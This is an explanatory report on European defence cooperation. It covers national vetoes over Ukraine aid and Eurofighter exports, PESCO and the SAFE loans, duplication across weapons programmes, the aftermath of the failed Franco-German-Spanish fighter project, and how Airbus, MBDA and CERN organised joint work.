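Péter Magyar replaced Orbán after Hungary's April 2026 election, and by June his government had told its partners it would stop blocking the fund, according to an AFP report in Space War, *EU debates using 6.6-bn-euro Ukraine arms fund as Hungary lifts veto*. The money was originally meant only to repay governments, but the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, wanted to spend some of it on new weapons. In September, governments agreed to take €4.7 billion as repayment and spend €1 billion on joint purchases for Ukraine and €900 million on training Ukrainian soldiers, according to the Slovak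 broadcaster ta3 in *Po rokoch padlo maďarské veto. Brusel odblokoval Ukrajine 6,6 miliardy eur* (2026).

In October the EU released the €4.7 billion in military aid reimbursements and €230 million of the training money (The Brussels Times, *EU releases €4.9b for Ukraine in military aid reimbursements and training boost*, 2026). In November it approved the €1 billion for drones, air defence and other equipment, with deliveries due by the end of 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU backs Ukraine with €1 billion boost as Russian aggression escalates*, 2026). About €670 million for training was still to be released.

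It is hard to tell how many weapons Ukraine went without because of the veto by Hungary, which has about 2 per cent of the EU's population. Many governments still sent arms at their own expense, but those that had counted on repayment had less money for the next shipment. When EU countries agreed to release the funds, Ukraine's defence ministry was so short of money that drone deliveries were at risk, according to Euronews' *EU countries agree to release long-stalled €6.6 billion in Ukraine aid* (2026).

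### Germany's power over Eurofighter exports

The Eurofighter's work shares also gave each partner a veto over exports. Britain can negotiate a sale, but Airbus builds the centre of the fuselage in Germany, and the German government has to license its export. If Germany refuses, Britain cannot deliver the aircraft.

In March 2018 Saudi Arabia signed an outline agreement with Britain for 48 Eurofighters. That October Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and Germany stopped arms exports to the country. Saudi Arabia was also using Eurofighters it had already bought from Britain in the war it was leading in Yemen. Germany dropped its objection to the sale in January 2024, citing Saudi Arabia's help in shooting down missiles aimed at Israel. By the end of 2025 Saudi Arabia had still not signed a contract. Germany's veto probably explains much of the delay up to 2024 but not the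 delay after that.

The Turkish government said in 2023 that it wanted 40 Eurofighters, but Germany held up the deal until July 2025. In October 2025 Turkey ordered 20 from Britain for up to £8 billion, with deliveries from 2030. Britain's final assembly line needed the work because Britain had not ordered a new Eurofighter for its own air force since 2009.

Governments have tried to limit such vetoes by agreement. France and Germany promised in 2019 not to oppose each other's exports of jointly developed weapons unless a sale threatened their direct interests or national security. Spain joined later. But each government judges for itself whether a sale is a threat, so the promise only reduces the uncertainty. This is why French senators still counted exports among the unsettled questions in the joint fighter project.

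Under the Defence Community, the Commissariat would have issued export licences, so Germany could not have blocked a sale alone. But it might have had to supply parts for a sale that most Germans opposed.

### Ways round the veto

One way round a veto is to leave out the governments that might use it. The EU treaties let willing states form a smaller defence group, called Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), which the Council set up in 2017. France wanted a small and ambitious group, while Germany wanted as many members as possible. Twenty-five states joined, and Denmark became the 26th in 2023, leaving only Malta outside. Most decisions that apply to the whole group still need unanimity, so PESCO avoids very few national vetoes at that level.

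By 2025 PESCO had about 75 projects, each run by agreement among its own members. In the model, three states approve a proposal 86 per cent of the time, while 27 states approve it only 25 per cent of the time. Smaller groups have fewer possible blockers, but they also have less money and fewer buyers. Tsikas, writing in European Interest, thinks willing governments should go further and use PESCO to build a permanent multinational force.

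Another way around a veto is to treat a defence question as an economic one. In March 2025 the European Commission proposed Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a scheme to lend governments up to €150 billion to buy weapons. It relied on a treaty article for economic emergencies, which allows the Council to act by qualified majority and without a vote in the European Parliament. Ministers adopted the scheme in about ten weeks. Hungary abstained and nobody voted against. The Parliament has challenged the legal basis in the EU's Court of Justice.

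SAFE is good evidence that majority voting can move defence money quickly, but weaker evidence that it could produce a joint weapon, because no government has to borrow and those that do mostly choose what to buy. Hungary itself applied for about €16 billion, although Magyar's government cut the request to €5.4 billion in September 2026, according to Euronews. Tsikas complains that SAFE largely funds national purchasing decisions and does little to encourage common programmes. He puts joint purchases at only about 20 per cent of EU countries' defence procurement. A scheme that forced governments to buy the same tank would probably have faced much more opposition.

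The EU can also subsidise its arms industry by qualified majority. In September 2026 ministers chose the first five "defence projects of common interest" under one such programme (Council of the EU, *European defence industry*, 2026).

Governments can also exempt reluctant members from paying. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine without making Hungary, Slovakia or the Czech Republic share the cost. ICDS reports that France and Germany then disagreed over whether the money should favour European arms makers or buy whatever was available soonest from abroad. Without a veto, governments still have to resolve disagreements between the largest countries.

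### The case for keeping vetoes

The strongest reason for a veto is that defence decisions can lead to deaths. Voters can remove their own government for sending soldiers to war, but not the other countries' foreign ministers who outvoted it. Scharpf begins his article with the trade-off that larger political units can do more, while smaller ones find it easier to make decisions that most of their people accept.

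Unanimity also blocks some decisions that would leave the group worse off. In the earlier example, six governments gained €600 million between them and the seventh lost €50 million. If the seventh stood to lose €700 million instead, the group would be €100 million worse off, but the decision would still pass under a rule requiring five votes out of seven. With a veto, the seventh would stop it, because the other six would gain too little to compensate it in full.

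Small states have particular reason to worry about being outvoted. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania together have a little over 1 per cent of the EU's population. Under qualified majority voting, they would need ten more states, or a few large ones, to block a decision. They also differ from France on NATO's role. ICDS writes that most states near Russia value European defence projects only if these complement NATO. They might fear that a majority could make them buy European weapons that arrive later than American ones.

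But one country's veto can hurt other small states. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have been among Ukraine's most generous supporters relative to their economies, and Hungary's block delayed repayments to them too. Germany's veto over Eurofighter exports gave German voters a say in where German parts went, but it hurt British workers, who had no vote in Germany.

A rule between unanimity and a qualified majority might keep much of the protection that a veto gives. If 27 states each independently accept a proposal with probability 0.95, it passes 25 per cent of the time under unanimity. It would pass 61 per cent of the time if governments could override one refusal, and 85 per cent if they could override two. With two overrides, a state with a serious objection would need two allies to block a proposal, which small states near Russia could probably find among their neighbours. Hungary might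 have found one in Slovakia, whose government also opposed sending arms to Ukraine.

Outvoted states could also have a right to stay out. Scharpf's *De-Constitutionalization and Majority Rule* (2016) considers how majority decisions could become legitimate in the EU and links this to "differentiated integration", in which some states go further than others. This works well for a loan or a training mission but less well for a fighter jet, because a partner that stays out withholds its money, orders and factories.

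Either change would be hard to adopt. To end unanimity on defence, all 27 states would have to ratify a new treaty, and Ireland would probably need a referendum.

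## Why joint programmes leave parallel national ones in place

France kept improving the Rafale throughout its nine years on the joint fighter, and Germany ordered American F-35s and more Eurofighters. Neither broke the agreement, which committed the partners to develop an aircraft together but not to stop buying or building others. Most joint weapons projects leave governments the same freedom, so Europe often pays for a joint programme and several national ones at once.

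### The treaty exemption

EU law normally requires governments to open large contracts to bidders from every member state. Article 346 of the EU's treaties allows a government to set these rules aside for weapons when it considers this necessary for its essential security interests. The EU's Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In 2008 it ruled against Italy, which for decades had bought Agusta helicopters, including some for police and firefighters, without inviting other bids.

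In 2009 the EU adopted a directive to open up defence contracts but kept the Article 346 exemption, which Andersson writes that governments then usually used. A 2015 report to the European Parliament found that the directive had little or no effect on Europe's arms industry, and another in 2020 found that exceptions were still common.

The Article 346 exemption lets a government keep an arms maker in business without asking whether a foreign firm would be cheaper. A joint project therefore often starts with two or three such firms, each with its own design team and a home government that will keep buying from it. But Article 346 doesn't require governments to protect these firms, and the 2009 directive also exempts joint development programmes from competitive bidding. Since the law doesn't clearly favour national projects over joint ones, governments must want national programmes for other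 reasons.

### Champions and insurance

One reason governments keep national programmes is that they may own part of the company that would lose work to a joint one. Italy holds about 30 per cent of Leonardo, and Germany holds a quarter of Hensoldt, which makes radars and other sensors. If either government gave up a national product for a joint one, it would reduce the value of its own shares as well as hurt its voters' jobs.

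Governments also keep national programmes as insurance in case their partners leave. Suppose a government thinks a joint fighter has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing. If it has disbanded its own design teams, a collapse would cost it €40 billion, so its expected loss is €12 billion. Keeping the teams busy would cost €5 billion but reduce the loss from a collapse to €10 billion. The expected bill is then €5 billion plus 30 per cent of €10 billion, or €8 billion, so the insurance is worth buying. (These figures are invented.)

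But a government that can leave cheaply will probably bargain harder, which makes a collapse more likely. If the chance of collapse rises to 50 per cent, the insured government expects to pay €10 billion, still less than €12 billion. Its uninsured partner's expected loss rises from €12 billion to €20 billion. That gives the partner more reason to insure itself, which weakens the joint project further.

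France had this kind of insurance. In 2024, while still in the joint project, the government announced a combat drone to fly with the Rafale F5, the next version of its national fighter. Three months after the joint project collapsed, the French procurement agency awarded the first five contracts to prepare for the F5, as Boero (2026) reports in *Ça s'accélère grandement pour le futur Rafale F5 français*. The full programme was due to start by the end of 2026.

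Governments share more easily when none of them has a product to protect. Andersson describes how 11 European countries joined the United States in 2008 to buy and operate heavy transport aircraft. The group has three American C-17s at a base in Hungary, and each member gets flying hours in proportion to its share. Six European countries share a fleet of Airbus tankers in a similar way. These countries were buying finished aircraft, so they had no design to argue over, and an hour of transport is useful to any army. National requirements differ much more for fighters. Spain flies Harrier jump jets from a ship without catapults, and only one modern fighter, a version of the F-35, could replace them on that ship.

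### Counting weapons

The best-known measure of duplication comes from a McKinsey analysis for the Munich Security Conference, which the European Commission publicised in 2017. It counted 178 major weapon systems in Europe and 30 in the United States. Draghi's 2024 report counted twelve types of tank in Europe and one in the United States.

| Source | What it counts | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
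| McKinsey, 2017 | Major weapons in service | 178 | 30 |
| McKinsey, 2017 | Tanks in service | 17 | 1 |
| Draghi, 2024 | Tanks in service | 12 | 1 |
| Andersson, 2023 | Tanks in production | 1 | 1 |
| Andersson, 2023 | Models in production, 13 kinds of weapon | 33 | 20 |

The last row totals the models that Andersson lists, from fighters and infantry vehicles to submarines. By that count, Europe has about 1.7 times as many types as the United States, whereas McKinsey's figures give almost six times as many. Most of the difference comes from old equipment. Several European countries were still flying Soviet-designed jets in 2017, and no joint programme could have undone those purchases.

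Andersson's list also shows duplication in tracked infantry fighting vehicles, of which the EU was making five types and the United States two, and in wheeled howitzers, of which the EU was making four and the United States none. But the list leaves out surface warships, and he concedes that Europe is more fragmented in naval shipbuilding. It also predates Poland's arrangement to assemble a South Korean tank at home. The United States spends much more on weapons, so even if it made as many types as the EU, each would usually have a longer production run.

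Old equipment still causes problems in a war. Draghi reported that EU countries had sent Ukraine ten types of howitzer that fire the same 155-millimetre shells but each need their own spare parts.

### How much governments buy together

In 2007 defence ministers set a target of spending 35 per cent of their equipment budgets on projects with other EU countries. The European Defence Agency, which helps governments coordinate their purchases, put the actual share at 11 per cent in 2020 and 18 per cent in 2021. Draghi gave 18 per cent for 2022, and Tsikas's more recent figure is only slightly higher. Countries face no penalty for missing the target, and the Commission has since proposed a new target of 40 per cent by 2030.

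These figures are rough because governments report their spending voluntarily and some reports are incomplete. The share also doesn't measure duplication directly. It rises when two countries buy the same tank together, even if their neighbours each buy a different one, and it can fall when countries rush to buy weapons in an emergency.

Draghi also reported that 78 per cent of the €75 billion that EU countries spent on weapons between mid-2022 and mid-2023 went to suppliers outside the EU. That year was unusual, because Poland was ordering American and South Korean weapons on a huge scale. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, later looked at European members of NATO over a longer period and found that about half of their spending went to European systems.

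The EU tries to encourage joint development through its European Defence Fund, which is worth about €8 billion over seven years and generally requires firms from at least three countries to work together. The fund averages about €1.1 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the €10.7 billion that Draghi says EU countries spent on defence research and development in 2022. Even when the fund pays for a prototype, governments only have to say they intend to buy the product or use the technology.

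The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reported in 2023 that the €90 million research scheme that preceded the fund had produced few results in time to guide the larger fund, and that the EU still lacked a long-term strategy for defence research. This is limited evidence about the fund itself, since the earlier scheme was small and paid only for research. The auditors had also warned in 2019 that the EU's new defence efforts, including the PESCO group, depended on member states' political will.

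### After the joint fighter

In Germany, eight companies announced a replacement within two days of the cancellation. AFP's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse* lists the members of "Team Gen 6" as Airbus, the missile maker MBDA and six German firms, including Hensoldt and the engine maker MTU. The companies asked the government to award contracts in the second half of 2026. Pistorius was also considering buying more F-35s or joining another country's programme.

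By November he had ruled out a purely German aircraft because the country's industry could not manage it alone. According to *Pistorius* (2026), a report on the German aviation site aero.de, his remaining options were for Germany to join GCAP or for Airbus to develop a fighter with other European partners for the early 2040s. He expected a decision in principle by the end of March 2027, almost ten months after the joint fighter collapsed.

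His officials seem to prefer the European partners. *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann 2026) describes a leaked ministry paper that recommends working with Sweden and Spain, which it says have very similar military needs to Germany's. The paper suggests a joint company between Airbus and Sweden's Saab, and proposes using Saab's Gripen E until the new aircraft is ready. Linnemann notes that someone may have leaked the paper to strengthen Germany's position in talks with the GCAP countries.

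The Swedish option would pair Germany with another experienced fighter maker, Saab. Sweden has made no firm commitment and is less far along in planning than Germany was in the cancelled project. Germany's aerospace association would accept Saab as an equal partner, but Dassault and Airbus also began with an equal split. A joint company might work better, though there is no evidence yet that Airbus and Saab would agree on who leads it.

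GCAP is due in 2035, several years earlier. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, invited Germany to take part in October. Then the Financial Times reported that Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, wanted to limit Germany to observer status, which Canada already has. Observers play no part in the design. According to the newspaper, Italy and Japan feared that another partner would slow the project and reduce their firms' share of the work. *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program* (Kington, 2026) reports that Italy strongly denied opposing German partnership. *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026) adds that Italy described observer status as only a first step towards full membership, but Linnemann doubts the denial.

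On 30 November the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, welcomed Germany's interest in joining GCAP, provided any expansion was done appropriately. She and Merz agreed that their defence ministers and company representatives would meet soon, according to Jiji Press's *Italian PM Welcomes Germany's Consideration to Join GCAP* (2026). Germany was still exploring a joint fighter with Sweden.

Spain has no fighter design of its own to return to. It ordered 45 more Eurofighters between 2022 and 2024 and ruled out the F-35 in 2025, according to Spanish press reports. Linnemann treats Spain as a certain partner in a new European project, so Spain's next fighter largely depends on what Germany decides.

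France moved faster. Two days after the cancellation, the defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, told parliament that almost all of the €2.5 billion invested in the joint fighter would help France continue alone, according to AFP's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*. Her claim is plausible because the partners had mostly paid for studies and components, though she had an obvious interest in denying that the money was wasted. According to Lausson, France plans to start work on a flying prototype in 2027 and on the production aircraft in 2029.

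France may still take partners. Trappier said in August that Dassault does not develop aircraft jointly with foreign countries but would offer them some form of cooperation, according to Boursorama's *Super Rafale* (2026). Lausson names Sweden and India as possible partners. Ruitenberg (2026) describes the plan as domestic development in *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse*.

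A national programme can also stall without a foreign veto. Vautrin warned in October that if parliament did not pass the 2027 budget by the end of the year, defence spending would stay at its 2026 level, €6.5 billion less than planned, and arms programmes would be blocked (Boursorama's *Programmes d'armement "bloqués"* (2026)). The prototype phase is due to begin in 2027, so it would probably be at risk.

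### What the duplicates are worth

If France, GCAP and a German-Swedish-Spanish group all go ahead, European countries will still be building three types of fighter. The square-root rule gives a rough estimate of the extra cost. If one country needs €50 billion to develop a fighter alone, Trappier's upper figure for a French one, each three-nation aircraft would cost about €87 billion, and the three projects together would cost €223 billion. A single aircraft shared by all seven countries would cost €132 billion, about €90 billion less.

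That estimate is fragile, not least because it assumes one aircraft would suit all seven air forces. By the matching rule for time, the seven-nation aircraft would also take about a third longer than a three-nation one, so governments that ran separate projects would be paying for speed as well as control.

Andersson defends duplication mainly because it preserves competition. Over three decades, the number of American companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to three, and the number making fixed-wing military aircraft fell from eight to three. In 2022 the Pentagon concluded that the loss of suppliers had weakened the pressure to innovate and cut prices. William Perry, the defence secretary who had encouraged the companies to merge, said in 2015 that more and smaller firms would have been better. Andersson adds that the Swedish CV90 infantry vehicle won orders from ten European countries,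 often after hard competition.

But producers only compete if buyers are willing to choose between them. The countries that build the Rafale, Eurofighter and Gripen have never bought one another's current fighters, though Germany would become an exception if it bought the Gripen E as a stopgap. The three jets compete for buyers outside Europe, such as Brazil, and in European countries that don't build their own. Article 346 therefore undermines part of the case for duplication, because it lets governments pay for several producers while protecting them from each other at home.

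Having several types of fighter also gives some protection against a fault that grounds all aircraft of one type. In 2018 the United States briefly grounded its F-35s to inspect their fuel tubes after a crash. A fault in the Eurofighter would not ground the Rafale. But the protection is limited, because pilots and mechanics trained on one aircraft can't simply switch to another.

The fallback argument has the strongest recent evidence. France could fall back on the Rafale after 1985, and four months after the 2026 collapse it had dates for the Rafale's successor. A fallback mostly helps the country that owns it, however. Germany might join a parallel programme, but Britain, Italy and Japan will set the terms.

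## What Airbus, MBDA and CERN did differently

Germany's position in late 2026 resembles Britain's in the 1970s, when Britain wanted to rejoin the Airbus airliner project, which France and West Germany had continued without it. Airbus, the missile maker MBDA and the physics laboratory CERN are the usual examples given to show that European countries can build things together, and proposed joint AI laboratories are often named after them. They have different owners, products and voting rules, so it isn't obvious what they have in common.

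### Britain leaves and the project survives

In September 1967 Britain, France and West Germany agreed to develop a 300-seat airliner, the A300. Britain and France would each do 37.5 per cent of the work and West Germany 25 per cent, according to *Trouble and strife*, part of Airbus' own history. France's Sud Aviation led the project, and Britain's Rolls-Royce was to supply the engines. At this stage the project looked much like a joint fighter programme, with national shares settled before anyone had bought an aircraft.

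Rolls-Royce had also promised the American company Lockheed an engine for a rival airliner, the TriStar, and Rolls-Royce's engineers spent most of their time on that engine. *Perfidious Albion*, an academic study that draws on British government records, describes a meeting at which Roger Béteille, the French engineer in charge of the A300, learned that its two engines would cost more than the TriStar's three. Béteille and a small team secretly designed a smaller A300 that could use any of three engines already in development.

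Britain withdrew in early 1969. The study attributes this to several causes, including weak public finances and a competing airliner that another British company wanted to build. The government was also paying for Concorde, the supersonic airliner it was developing with France, and the treaty did not allow it to cancel. Once the A300 no longer needed a purpose-built Rolls-Royce engine, Britain had less reason to stay.

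West Germany then offered to pay up to half of the cost if France did the same. The British firm Hawker Siddeley, which was designing the wings, stayed on as a subcontractor. It invested £35 million of its own money, and the German government lent it more. The project therefore kept Britain's best contribution after the British government left. This would be much harder with a fighter, because the departing government is also a buyer and controls exports of the parts. When France left the Eurofighter project, for example, the French manufacturer Dassault left too.

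Britain rejoined Airbus in January 1979, when British Aerospace, which had absorbed Hawker Siddeley, bought a 20 per cent stake. That was little more than half the share Britain had once held.

### One organisation facing the airlines

France's Aérospatiale and West Germany's Deutsche Airbus set up Airbus Industrie in December 1970 as a consortium, each owning half. Spain's CASA bought 4.2 per cent the next year. The partner companies made the parts, while the consortium handled design, flight tests, sales and customer support as a single organisation, according to Airbus' *First order, first flight*. FlightGlobal notes that this arrangement kept government agencies out of management, although governments still lent money for development.

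The partners still divided the work by country. The French made the cockpit, the controls and part of the central fuselage, and the Germans made most of the rest of the fuselage. The British made the wings, the Dutch made the wings' moving parts, and the Spanish later made the horizontal tail. Felix Kracht, who organised production, insisted that the partners never duplicate a job or split it between sites. The A300 had one assembly line, in Toulouse, while Concorde had two assembly lines and two sales teams, and the Eurofighter would later have four assembly lines.

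The division of work also did not depend on what each government paid. Airways' *12/18/1970* puts Hawker Siddeley's share of manufacturing at 20 per cent, when the British government was contributing nothing. Under ESA's return rule, British firms would have had no claim to any of it. Béteille chose Hawker Siddeley because he admired its work on an earlier airliner. Each partner then kept its specialism from one model to the next, which avoided a new quarrel over every aircraft but made a poor supplier hard to replace.

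Béteille consulted Air France and Lufthansa, and visited United, TWA and American Airlines to learn what they wanted. Airbus adopted English as its working language and avoided metric measurements, because most airlines already flew American aircraft. It kept its accounts in dollars. It bought an American engine, on condition that the French company Snecma helped make it. The governments that ordered the A400M, by contrast, rejected a Canadian engine that was 20 per cent cheaper.

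The A300 first flew in October 1972, a month ahead of schedule, but airlines were slow to buy it. For more than a year from the end of 1975 Airbus sold almost none, and finished aircraft stood unsold in Toulouse. In 1977 it lent four to the American airline Eastern, which ordered 23 after a six-month trial. Even the partners' own airlines could buy from competitors. British Airways ordered Boeing 757s in 1978, while Britain was negotiating its return to Airbus.

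The test was easier at first because Airbus's first customer was Air France, which the French state owned. But Airbus could not survive on orders from one or two national airlines, while the Eurofighter's builders could count on hundreds of orders from the governments that had chosen them.

### Loans that depended on sales

Governments financed much of the development through loans known as launch aid. Suppose a government lends €1 billion and the manufacturer agrees to repay €2.5 million for each of the first 500 aircraft it delivers. If it delivers 500, the government gets back €1.25 billion. If it delivers 200, the government gets back €500 million and bears the loss. (These figures are invented.)

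Launch aid put less pressure on Airbus than an ordinary loan, which it would have had to repay however badly the aircraft sold. It put more pressure on Airbus than a grant, and it gave finance ministries a reason to ask whether airlines wanted the aircraft. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit such support to a third of a model's development cost, so the companies had to risk more of their own money. Competition from Boeing probably put more pressure on Airbus than the loans did.

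The United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about European support for Airbus in 2004, and the Europeans complained about American support for Boeing. In 2010 a WTO panel found that European governments had provided Airbus with about $15 billion in launch aid, covering every model it had produced, according to *Fighting unfair trade practices*, a summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). Leeham News' *What the WTO held* (2010) quotes the panel's description of the contracts as unsecured loans "at below-market interest rates". USTR also stresses that the money allowed Airbus to launch new aircraft by offsetting their huge costs and risks. Airbus would agree, so its success can't be credited to good management alone.

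Both sides lost. In 2019 the WTO allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods, and a year later it allowed the EU to put tariffs on $4 billion of American goods, according to Air Freight News. The two sides suspended these tariffs for five years in June 2021, and the EU extended its suspension in July 2026.

A new loan has since endangered the truce. In June 2026 the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, said it would lend Airbus €3 billion for research and development. *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained in October that his office still had no details of the loan and warned that it might violate the 2021 deal. *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (Naharnet, 2026) reports that the EU rejected the complaint. State finance for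 a joint commercial product can therefore provoke foreign governments decades after the product succeeds.

### From consortium to company

The Airbus consortium operated for thirty years even though its owners had to agree unanimously on any decision they took. It managed this partly because it had few owners, and they left a good deal to the consortium's managers. If four partners each independently accept 95 per cent of proposals, the chance that they all accept ten in a row is only 13 per cent, but the chance that they all accept two in a row is 66 per cent.

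By the mid-1990s Airbus's market share had stuck at around 30 per cent, and its managing director, Jean Pierson, said the consortium had reached its "genetic limits". The need for unanimity was delaying major business decisions. The partners were also both owners and suppliers, and nobody could see what each aircraft cost. If a partner with a fifth of the shares charged €1 million too much for a set of wings, it gained €1 million as a supplier and lost only €200,000 as an owner.

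An attempt to form a single company collapsed in 1998 because the partners disagreed about what their businesses were worth. Insiders told FlightGlobal that the French partner had blocked it for fear of losing influence. The owners then had a stronger reason to reorganise, because they wanted to spend $11 billion on the largest airliner ever built and could not do so otherwise. The French, German and Spanish partners also merged into one group, EADS, which left only EADS and Britain's BAE Systems to agree. They made the deal in June 2000, and the new company took over in early 2001, with EADS owning 80 per cent.

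By then, Airbus had already caught up with Boeing as a consortium and won half the market, so full integration can't explain its rise. It can at most explain how Airbus kept its position.

### The A380 wiring failure

The A380, the airliner that prompted the merger, soon showed how much of the old structure remained. The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006) describes noses from France, fuselages from Germany, wings from Britain and tails from Spain, all made for a parent company with one French and one German chief executive. Noël Forgeard, who ran Airbus, tried to get engineers in every country to use the same design program, Catia 5.

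Shelley reports in *What can go wrong when you give IT the large* that Airbus's French and British offices used version 5 of the design software while the German and Spanish offices stayed with version 4. Engineers in Hamburg could not add their wiring changes to the shared three-dimensional model in France. When the German fuselage sections reached Toulouse, workers could not join them to the French ones as planned.

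Software was only part of the trouble. According to Aviation Strategy's *Airbus*, Hamburg had no experience assembling such complex wide-body aircraft, and it got some of this work because Airbus needed launch aid from four governments. Many of the wires were also aluminium, which is lighter than copper but bulkier, so they were harder to fit into the available space.

By October 2006 the A380 was two years late. Time (2006) reported that the delay would reduce profits by an estimated €4.8 billion, more than half of Airbus's planned budget for the aircraft, and cash flow by €6.3 billion. Airbus also owed airlines penalties for late delivery. Wings reported that Emirates, the largest customer, was reviewing its options. That November FedEx cancelled its order for ten A380s and bought Boeing 777s. The governments that had ordered the A400M, which was even later, waived damages and paid extra.

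The owners reacted quickly. Forgeard and Airbus's chief executive, Gustav Humbert, resigned that summer. Humbert's successor, Christian Streiff, announced a plan to save €2 billion a year by 2010, then resigned after about three months in the job because EADS would not give him the control he wanted. In 2007 Airbus began cutting 10,000 jobs and merging its national centres into international ones. That July, EADS replaced its two chief executives and two chairmen with one of each. In 2013 it ended the shareholder pact that had given a French and a German bloc control of its strategy.

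Politics still influenced Airbus, which spread its job cuts across its four home countries, with 4,300 in France and 3,700 in Germany. But the location of work had become less tied to ownership. Britain's BAE sold its 20 per cent stake in October 2006, and Airbus still makes its wings in Wales.

The A380 is weaker evidence against national work shares than it first appears. No governments divided up the work on Boeing's 787, but it still reached its first customer more than three years late, in 2011, after Boeing had left much of the design to suppliers in several countries. Large aircraft are hard to design at many sites, whoever owns the sites. The A380 does show that owning every site did not give Airbus's managers control over them. Forgeard had far more formal authority over Hamburg than Dassault ever had over Airbus in the joint fighter project, but he still could not get the engineers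 there to change their software.

Airbus repaired the wiring problem but not the aircraft's sales. It stopped making the A380 in 2021 after building 251.

### MBDA and agreed dependence

MBDA is the closest thing to Airbus in weapons. Chauveau (2016), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, a report to the French parliament, traces it to a Franco-British merger in 1996, which expanded in 2001 to include British, French and Italian missile businesses. Airbus and BAE Systems each own 37.5 per cent, and Italy's Leonardo owns the rest. The company bought a German missile maker in 2006. According to a Wall Street Journal article in To Vima, people often describe it as the European defence company that works.

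The merger did not remove national duplication. More than a decade later, the French government complained in a bill that MBDA's French and British subsidiaries still had overlapping capacity to develop and make missiles, and that the two countries were paying twice for the same investment (Assemblée nationale). The company could not fix this alone, because each government controlled the movement of secret information and weapons parts and wanted to keep key skills at home.

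France and Britain therefore signed a treaty in September 2015. It let MBDA concentrate its work on missile data links and actuators (the devices that move a missile's fins) in Britain, and its work on missile computers and test equipment in France. Work on warheads, navigation sensors, algorithms and software stayed in both countries under joint teams. Chauveau expected about 600 French and 400 British employees to work in these teams, with two French and two British heads.

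The text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2016), deals with several of the problems that troubled the joint fighters:

- Neither government may normally pay to rebuild a skill that has moved to the other country.
- Each must keep supplies flowing in peace, crisis or war.
- Each can refuse the other's exports only for reasons of foreign policy or national security, and never while promoting an equivalent weapon to the same customer.
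- MBDA's two subsidiaries can share what they learn, and both governments can use it for defence without paying a levy.
- MBDA may distribute its factories and laboratories by commercial judgement, but must consult the governments before changes that might hurt one of them.

Governments still compare the work their countries get with what they pay, but over many programmes and years instead of contract by contract. If a country gets less than its share of work on one missile, that need not force anyone to move work.

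Neither government gave up its veto. A committee with one member from each side decides by consensus, and the company attends without a vote. Either government can leave with two years' notice, after which each must help the other recover the skills it gave up. That makes the dependence easier to accept. Trappier wanted similar protection before Dassault shared its knowledge with Airbus, although he doubted that a country could ever recover a skill it had given up.

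MBDA had advantages that a fighter company would lack. France and Britain already used the same cruise missile, under different names. A missile can also go on more than one type of aircraft, so MBDA profits from rival fighters. Chauveau estimated that sales of the Rafale to Qatar and Egypt would bring MBDA about €2.8 billion in orders, and the company also expected to supply missiles for Kuwait's Eurofighters. Dassault and Airbus, by contrast, could not both win when a country chose its next fighter.

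Defaiya's *MBDA* (2026) reports that the company's missile output doubled between 2023 and the end of 2025, and that it planned a further 40 per cent increase in 2026. By then it had a backlog of €44 billion in orders, according to Flight International. This growth is mostly a result of the war in Ukraine, which has increased orders for missile makers everywhere, so it is poor evidence that MBDA's structure makes missiles cheaper or quicker to develop.

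### CERN

CERN pools more sovereignty than Airbus or MBDA needed. Under its founding convention, members pay roughly in proportion to national income, so Germany provides about a fifth of the budget, but each member has one vote in the Council. The Council takes most decisions by simple majority and adopts the budget by two thirds. Members must fund the whole basic programme, whereas ESA's members choose most of what they pay for.

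The convention also bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results. No company loses an advantage when a German physicist learns how a French one designed a magnet. In 1993, CERN even put the software for the World Wide Web, its most valuable by-product, in the public domain.

In the late 1960s several member states did fight to have CERN's next large accelerator built on their own territory, and Britain at first refused to take part in the project. The argument ended after John Adams, the British engineer leading the project, proposed building it beside the existing laboratory near Geneva, where the older accelerator could feed particles into the new one. This was cheaper and avoided choosing a new host country. The Council approved the plan in 1971, and the machine started working in 1976.

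CERN's large contributors have more influence than their single votes imply. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members voted to build the Large Hadron Collider, but Germany and Britain held up approval until December while they pressed the host states, France and Switzerland, to pay more. In 1996 Germany demanded lower contributions, and the Council cut everyone's. CERN had to borrow money to finish the collider. It started in 2008, three years late, broke down within days and took more than a year to repair.

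CERN's funding was still more dependable than a national budget. The United States began building a larger collider in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion, as costs kept rising. Congress could do this alone because the United States had full control of the project. European governments could cut their funding for CERN, but none could cancel its collider by withdrawing alone.

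CERN also tries to spread contracts among its members. Its *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* calls a country "poorly balanced" for supply contracts if its return coefficient, which is like ESA's, is below 1. For services, the threshold is 0.40 (CERN).

CERN gives firms from poorly balanced countries a chance to match the lowest bid. Suppose a firm from a well-balanced country makes the lowest bid, 1 million Swiss francs, and a firm from a poorly balanced country bids 1.15 million. The second firm can have the contract if it cuts its price to 1 million, so CERN pays the lowest price either way. The offer is limited to bids within 20 per cent of the lowest (CERN 2023), so a firm that had bid 1.25 million would not get it.

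Return rules can still raise costs indirectly, because a firm that expects to lose a contract after making the best offer may stop bidding. CERN can also restrict some tenders to firms from the 12 members with the lowest returns. *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules*, by Lara, who was CERN's head of procurement, lists less competition and possibly higher prices among the drawbacks. It also describes a "yo-yo effect", in which a country's firms drop out of these tenders as soon as its return recovers. Bastianin and Del Bo studied companies that had registered to supply the collider and found that technology strongly affected who received orders, though return rules and a bias towards home firms mattered too.

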